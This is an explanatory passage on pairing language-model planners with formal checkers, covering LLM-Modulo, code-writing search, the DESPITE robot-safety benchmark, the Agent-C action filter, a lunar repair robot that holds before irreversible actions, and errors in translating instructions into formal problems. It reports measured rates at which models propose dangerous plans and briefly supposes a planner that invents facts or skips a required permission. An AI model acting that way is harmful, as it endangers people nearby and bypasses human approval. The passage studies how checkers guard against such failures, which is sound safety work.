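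The usual remedy is to have the language model propose a plan and a conventional program, the checker, accept or reject it. If the checker works, every accepted plan is correct according to the checker's model, however bad the language model is at planning. Whether the system finds a plan at all still depends on the language model, because the checker can only accept or reject the plans it is given.

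### Proposing, checking and trying again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, made this argument for large language models (LLMs). Their framework, LLM-Modulo, is a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics tests the plan.
3. If every critic responsible for a hard constraint accepts the plan, the system returns it.
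4. Otherwise, a controller turns the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

Hard constraints include preconditions, deadlines and budgets. One critic for hard constraints is VAL, a program that follows a plan step by step through an action model written in PDDL. Other critics judge style and can be language models themselves, since a mistake about style does not make a plan incorrect.

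Correctness in this design comes from the hard critics. Completeness, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, depends on whether the model can generate all the relevant candidates. Suppose that a valid plan exists and that each round produces one with probability p, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance of success within k rounds is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each round independently has probability p of producing a valid plan, the probability of success tends to 1 as the number of rounds grows, for any p above zero. Under these assumptions the loop is probabilistically complete, like a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT). With p = 0.1, it succeeds within 15 rounds 79% of the time, but with p = 0.01, only 14% of the time. A real language model may not meet these assumptions, because it can keep returning the same flawed plan. The critics' feedback may raise p, and the controller can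 vary the prompts to draw out different plans, but there is no proof that either works.

In experiments from that time, GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of 600 block-stacking problems, and feedback from VAL raised this to 82% within 15 rounds. When the actions and objects were given misleading names, which makes no difference to a conventional planner, GPT-4 alone solved at most 4% of the problems, and feedback from VAL raised this only to about 10%. Every plan that passed VAL was correct in both versions, but the loop failed on about 90% of the renamed problems, even though block-stacking problems always have a solution.

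In one test, GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a separate checker. It had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and went on to return wrong ones. A conservative check errs only by rejecting valid answers, but GPT-4 also accepted invalid ones, so it guaranteed neither correctness nor completeness.

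Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on any problem it can handle. They recommend the loop between language model and checker for problems that are hard to express in a planner's language. In a travel-planning test with budgets and preferences, the best earlier method with GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on 0.7% of requests. Adding automatic critics raised the success rate about sixfold, but most requests still did not get an acceptable plan.

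### Language models that write the search

A designer can restore completeness by using the language model to write code for the search rather than to carry out the search. In *Thought of Search* (2024), Katz, Kokel and colleagues criticised planning methods that call a language model at every step of a search, since these are slow and neither correct nor complete. They proposed asking the model to write two short functions instead. The successor function lists the states that can follow a given state, and the goal test checks whether a state satisfies the goal. An ordinary search algorithm then uses this code without calling the model again. With a few calls to the model and some human feedback on the code, they solved every problem in four test sets.

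The successor function is an action model written as code, so the search is correct if the function is sound, and complete if the function is complete. One of the four test sets was the 24 Game, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. A successor function that always divided the larger number by the smaller would be sound, but the search would never find 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), which makes 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6. A programmer can inspect the code once and then use it for every problem of that kind, instead of checking plans one at a time.

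*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares two other kinds of program written by a language model. A policy picks the next action directly, while a value function scores states so that a search can try the promising ones first. The policies were faster on simple problems, but search with value functions solved more of the complex ones. A bad score only delays a search, which can still reach every state, whereas a bad action picked by a policy may leave the agent unable to reach the goal.

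The same experiments found that correctness was important for performance, measured as the number of problems solved within a time limit, but completeness was "not always necessary". A program that misses a few plans loses little by that measure. However, a user can conclude from a refusal that no plan exists only if the program is complete.

### What newer models have changed

Kambhampati and colleagues reported in 2024 that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. Newer models do far better, at least on short plans. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on DESPITE, a set of 12,279 robot tasks. On the 1,044 tasks used for the main comparison, five models produced a valid plan more than 90% of the time, and three of those exceeded 99%. These tasks differ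 from the block-stacking tests in that they typically need only four or five actions and the actions do not have misleading names.

DESPITE measures safety separately from whether a plan reaches its goal. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table reaches the goal but leaves the knife within the child's reach, while putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer is safe. Zhang and colleagues write each danger as a conditional effect of an action. For example, placing the knife on the table raises a danger counter if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if the counter is still zero at the end. Because the counter records any danger along the way, this one test covers the whole run.

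Each task has two formal versions, one with a danger counter and one without. The language model receives only the version without the counter and must infer from the context what might be harmful. A validator then runs the model's plan through both versions and classes it as invalid, valid but dangerous, or valid and safe. The same plan always gets the same verdict, unlike in tests where another language model is the judge.

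The table gives results for five of the models. The last column is the share of tasks on which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan could be carried out.

| Model | Valid plans | Danger avoided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% |
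| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best of the 23 planners, but its plans were dangerous on more than a quarter of the tasks (the paper gives both 28.3% and 28.7%). GPT-5 was the safest, but nearly one in five of its valid plans was dangerous.

The share of plans that were both valid and safe was close to the valid-plan rate multiplied by the danger-avoidance rate. For the larger Llama model, this would be 0.525 × 0.520, or about 27%. One would expect this result if the abilities to find a working plan and to notice danger were almost unrelated. Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase of 26.8 percentage points in valid plans but only 4.5 points in danger avoidance. So the larger of these models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

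Models avoided danger less often when the safe plan needed extra actions, like opening and closing the drawer. They also had particular trouble with social and privacy harms, although those tasks had shorter plans. In one failure, a delivery robot interrupted a church service instead of waiting. The strongest models in the test date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

In a system with a checker, these results apply to the proposer. A checker given the danger conditions would reject every dangerous plan, since the validator detects them all. But DESPITE has these conditions only because someone wrote them for each task. If a hospital never thought to forbid interrupting a service, its checker would have no rule against it. Better models reduce the number of rounds the loop needs and may identify harms that nobody listed. A hospital that needs a guarantee still needs the checker, because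 a model that avoided danger on every test could fail on the next task.

A checker that stops most unsafe actions also does not ensure that the agent finds safe ones. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that two small models completed very few customer-service tasks within the rules, with or without a checker blocking their actions.

A checker can be more helpful if it steers the model towards an action that the rules allow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one such system, Agent-C. It applies rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening their account, while the language model is still writing its next action. If the action would break a rule, the model has to write a different one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task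 completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The rules cover a few retail and airline tasks. Because Agent-C considers one action at a time, it could still lead the agent into a state from which there is no good way to continue, as a one-step filter can.

### A guarantee that holds for any proposer

The loops above check a plan against a model in which every fact is known, but a robot often has to check its actions with incomplete information, and gathering more takes time. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that use a language model to plan equipment repairs at an uncrewed lunar base. In its main example, a power unit has failed because of a broken module, and the spare listed in the inventory is unusable. The only working modules are in units that are still switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the robot needs permission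 from Earth. An answer takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set.

The robot records each fact as true, false or unknown. It starts from a small body of trusted knowledge, such as the surveyed positions of the equipment. The inventory is not part of this, because it may be wrong, and neither are the language model's own claims. The planner can use both as guesses, but only measurements can change the robot's recorded knowledge. After an action, the sensors give one of three verdicts on each expected effect:

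| Verdict | What the robot records |
|---|---|
| Verified | The effect happened |
| Refuted | The effect did not happen |
| Inconclusive | Unknown, even if the fact was known before |

The third verdict, neither yes nor no, matters when, for example, the camera does not show where the robot has put a module. A yes-or-no verdict would force the robot to record something it had not observed.

Huang and colleagues then apply different tests to reversible and irreversible actions. The robot may take a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false, but it may take an irreversible action only if it knows that every precondition is true. So it can reach for a spare that might not be there, because it would lose only a little time if the spare were missing. It cannot remove a module from a live unit while the answer from Earth is unknown, because "Earth has given permission" is a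 precondition of that action.

When the planner proposes an irreversible action with unknown preconditions, the program that runs the plan looks for the fastest set of observations that would determine whether all the preconditions hold before their deadlines. Reading a serial number takes 5.7 seconds, and asking Earth takes 308.5 seconds. If Earth sets after 925 seconds, the robot has to send its request within the first 616.5 seconds. If no set of observations can meet the deadlines, the robot stops, which Huang and colleagues call a *certified hold*.

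Their first theorem guarantees that the robot never takes an irreversible action while any of the action's preconditions is false. This holds for any planner, even one that makes up facts or tries to skip the permission, and for any inventory, even one whose entries are all wrong. The proof goes step by step through a run. The robot's knowledge is correct at the start, and each measurement or verdict keeps it correct. An irreversible action requires every precondition to be known true, so every precondition is true when the robot acts.

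The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The trusted knowledge at the start is correct.
- Conclusive measurements and verdicts are never wrong.
- The robot's actions change only the facts listed as their effects.
- Any fact that can change by itself is one that the robot reads again just before each action, and it does not change between the reading and the action.
- A reversible action that the robot tries when its preconditions are false has no effect.

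None of these assumptions concerns the language model, so engineers can test the sensors and equipment before launch and use any planner. The assumptions can still fail. In simulated rover runs, 0.7% of sensor readings were wrong. When Huang and colleagues added random errors to a simpler simulation, they saw no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four at 10%. These errors were independent of each other, whereas low sunlight at the lunar pole could make several readings wrong at once.

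The theorem also covers only harm that the preconditions describe, and only for actions that someone has classed as irreversible. Picking up and putting down an object are classed as reversible. Yet in five of the 58 simulated runs that used this method, an object ended up somewhere other than on a support. The robot cannot pick things up from the ground, so the planner gave up. These failures did not violate the theorem, even though the robot could not undo them.

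### What the theorem leaves out about reaching the goal

The first theorem proves nothing about reaching the goal. A planner that never proposed any action would satisfy it.

Another theorem in the paper does concern completion. It says that, with probability 1, a run ends either with the goal verified by measurement or in a certified hold. This requires the first theorem's assumptions and four more:

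- The planner is complete: it returns a valid plan of limited length whenever one exists.
- Such a plan exists from every state of knowledge that the robot can reach before it stops.
- Sensors can settle every fact except Earth's permission without a deadline.
- Each attempt at a possible action has at least some fixed chance of working and of giving conclusive measurements, regardless of earlier attempts.

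The last condition is a form of fairness, which a dead motor would violate. The first condition is the main obstacle. Huang and colleagues say that it cannot be proved for a foundation model, the general term for large models like the one they used, so they limit the number of actions and planner calls. With these limits, the safety theorem still holds, but completion is no longer guaranteed.

A certified hold is also weaker than a proof that no safe plan exists. It shows only that the robot cannot safely take one particular irreversible action for the rest of the mission. Their program stops after any refusal from Earth, so if the planner asked to remove a module from one unit when it could have safely used a different unit, the robot would stop even though a safe repair was still possible. The hold shows that the goal is unreachable only if there is no way to reach it without the blocked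 action.

The tests compared this method with two older ways of acting on uncertain knowledge. The first row of results comes from simplified trials with sound sensors and deliberately faulty planners. The other rows come from 27 runs per method in a detailed simulation of the rover.

| | New method | Require certainty for every action | Act unless a precondition is known false |
|---|---|---|---|
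| Trials with a hazardous action | 0% | 0% | 7.4–8.3% |
| Missions completed (of 27) | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |

Requiring certainty for every action prevented no more hazardous actions than the new method did, and it could leave the robot stuck. Suppose the robot does not know what it is holding and has not yet checked whether any shelf is free. It needs empty jaws to read a serial number on a shelf, but the strict rule does not let it put the object down until it knows that a shelf is free, so it can do neither. Huang and colleagues exhaustively searched 30 of the states in which the robot had got stuck, and 29 had no valid plan under the strict rule. The new method lets the robot try a shelf that may be occupied, because a failed attempt does no harm.

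Across all 16 missions, the new method completed 44 of 48 ordinary runs, including all 18 in which the robot's list of facts lacked the cause of the fault, such as a closed shutter that made a unit overheat. The completion theorem does not apply to those 18 runs, and the language model had to work out the repair itself. Hand-written procedures completed all seven routine missions but none of the seven with unforeseen faults. After engineers spent 39 minutes revising the procedures, they completed four of the six missions targeted by the revisions.

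All of these were simulations with one language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The mission times leave out the time the model spent thinking, which was 744 seconds in a typical run with the new method. Slower decisions do not affect the safety theorem, because the program checks the deadlines when it acts. But they would leave the robot less time to get an answer from Earth, so more missions could end in a hold.

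### When the error is in the translation

In another approach, used in the LLM+P system that Liu and colleagues described in 2023, the language model translates the user's instruction into a formal problem and a conventional planner does all the planning. Such a planner can guarantee correctness and completeness, which a language model cannot. Kambhampati and colleagues object that this brings back the limits of conventional planners, since the user's problem must fit the planner's language and the search may take too long. The more serious difficulty for safety is that both guarantees apply to the translated problem, which may not be the one the user meant.

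Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot, "Take the parcel to the office, but don't carry it through the laboratory." In the action model, the parcel is either in a room or on the robot's tray. The language model could translate the second half of the sentence in several ways:

| Translation | Effect |
|---|---|
| At the end, the parcel is not in the laboratory | The robot may carry the parcel through the laboratory, because the condition applies only at the end |
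| The parcel is never in the laboratory | The robot may still carry it through, because the model counts the parcel as being on the tray |
| The robot is never in the laboratory | The route is safe, but a robot that starts in the laboratory without the parcel has no plan |
| The robot is never in the laboratory with the parcel on its tray | This is what the nurse asked for |

All four are valid formal conditions, so a program that checks only grammar accepts them. VAL cannot find the error either if it tests the plan against the same translation. With either of the first two, a correct planner may send the parcel through the laboratory, and the checker will confirm that the plan meets every constraint. With the third, a complete planner may correctly report that no plan exists for a task the robot could have done safely.

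In the one benchmark for which Dantas and colleagues report figures, language models often produced translations that looked right but meant something else. GPT-4o produced formal problems with valid grammar 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations meant the same as the reference version. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues give these figures the lowest rating for certainty. The figures come from older models on a single set of problems, so they are weak evidence about current models. The benchmark also required the whole problem to match the reference, but a planner may sometimes find a good plan from a slightly wrong translation.

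Better proposers make fewer of these errors, but their output still has to be checked. Some translation systems ask the user about ambiguous phrases, and others break a long requirement into smaller parts. According to the review, both methods help, but neither guarantees the right meaning. A second program cannot guarantee it by itself either, because what the nurse wants is fully stated only in ordinary language.

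Systems that don't translate instructions also have this problem, because someone has to write the rules for VAL, the danger conditions in DESPITE and the preconditions for the lunar robot. But an expert can review these once and use them for many tasks. In LLM-Modulo, a language model may help draft the action model, which a human expert then corrects and approves for each new kind of problem. If a language model instead writes a new constraint for every request, someone has to review each one to get the same assurance.

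Testing a translation on a case with no safe plan can help reveal errors. On the hospital's ordinary floor plan, the planner may happen to choose the corridor, so the nurse would see nothing wrong with either of the first two translations. If she closes the corridor in the model, no safe delivery remains. A complete planner given the correct constraint must then report that no plan exists, but given either faulty constraint, it will return the route through the laboratory. An incomplete planner might fail to find that route, leaving the error hidden.
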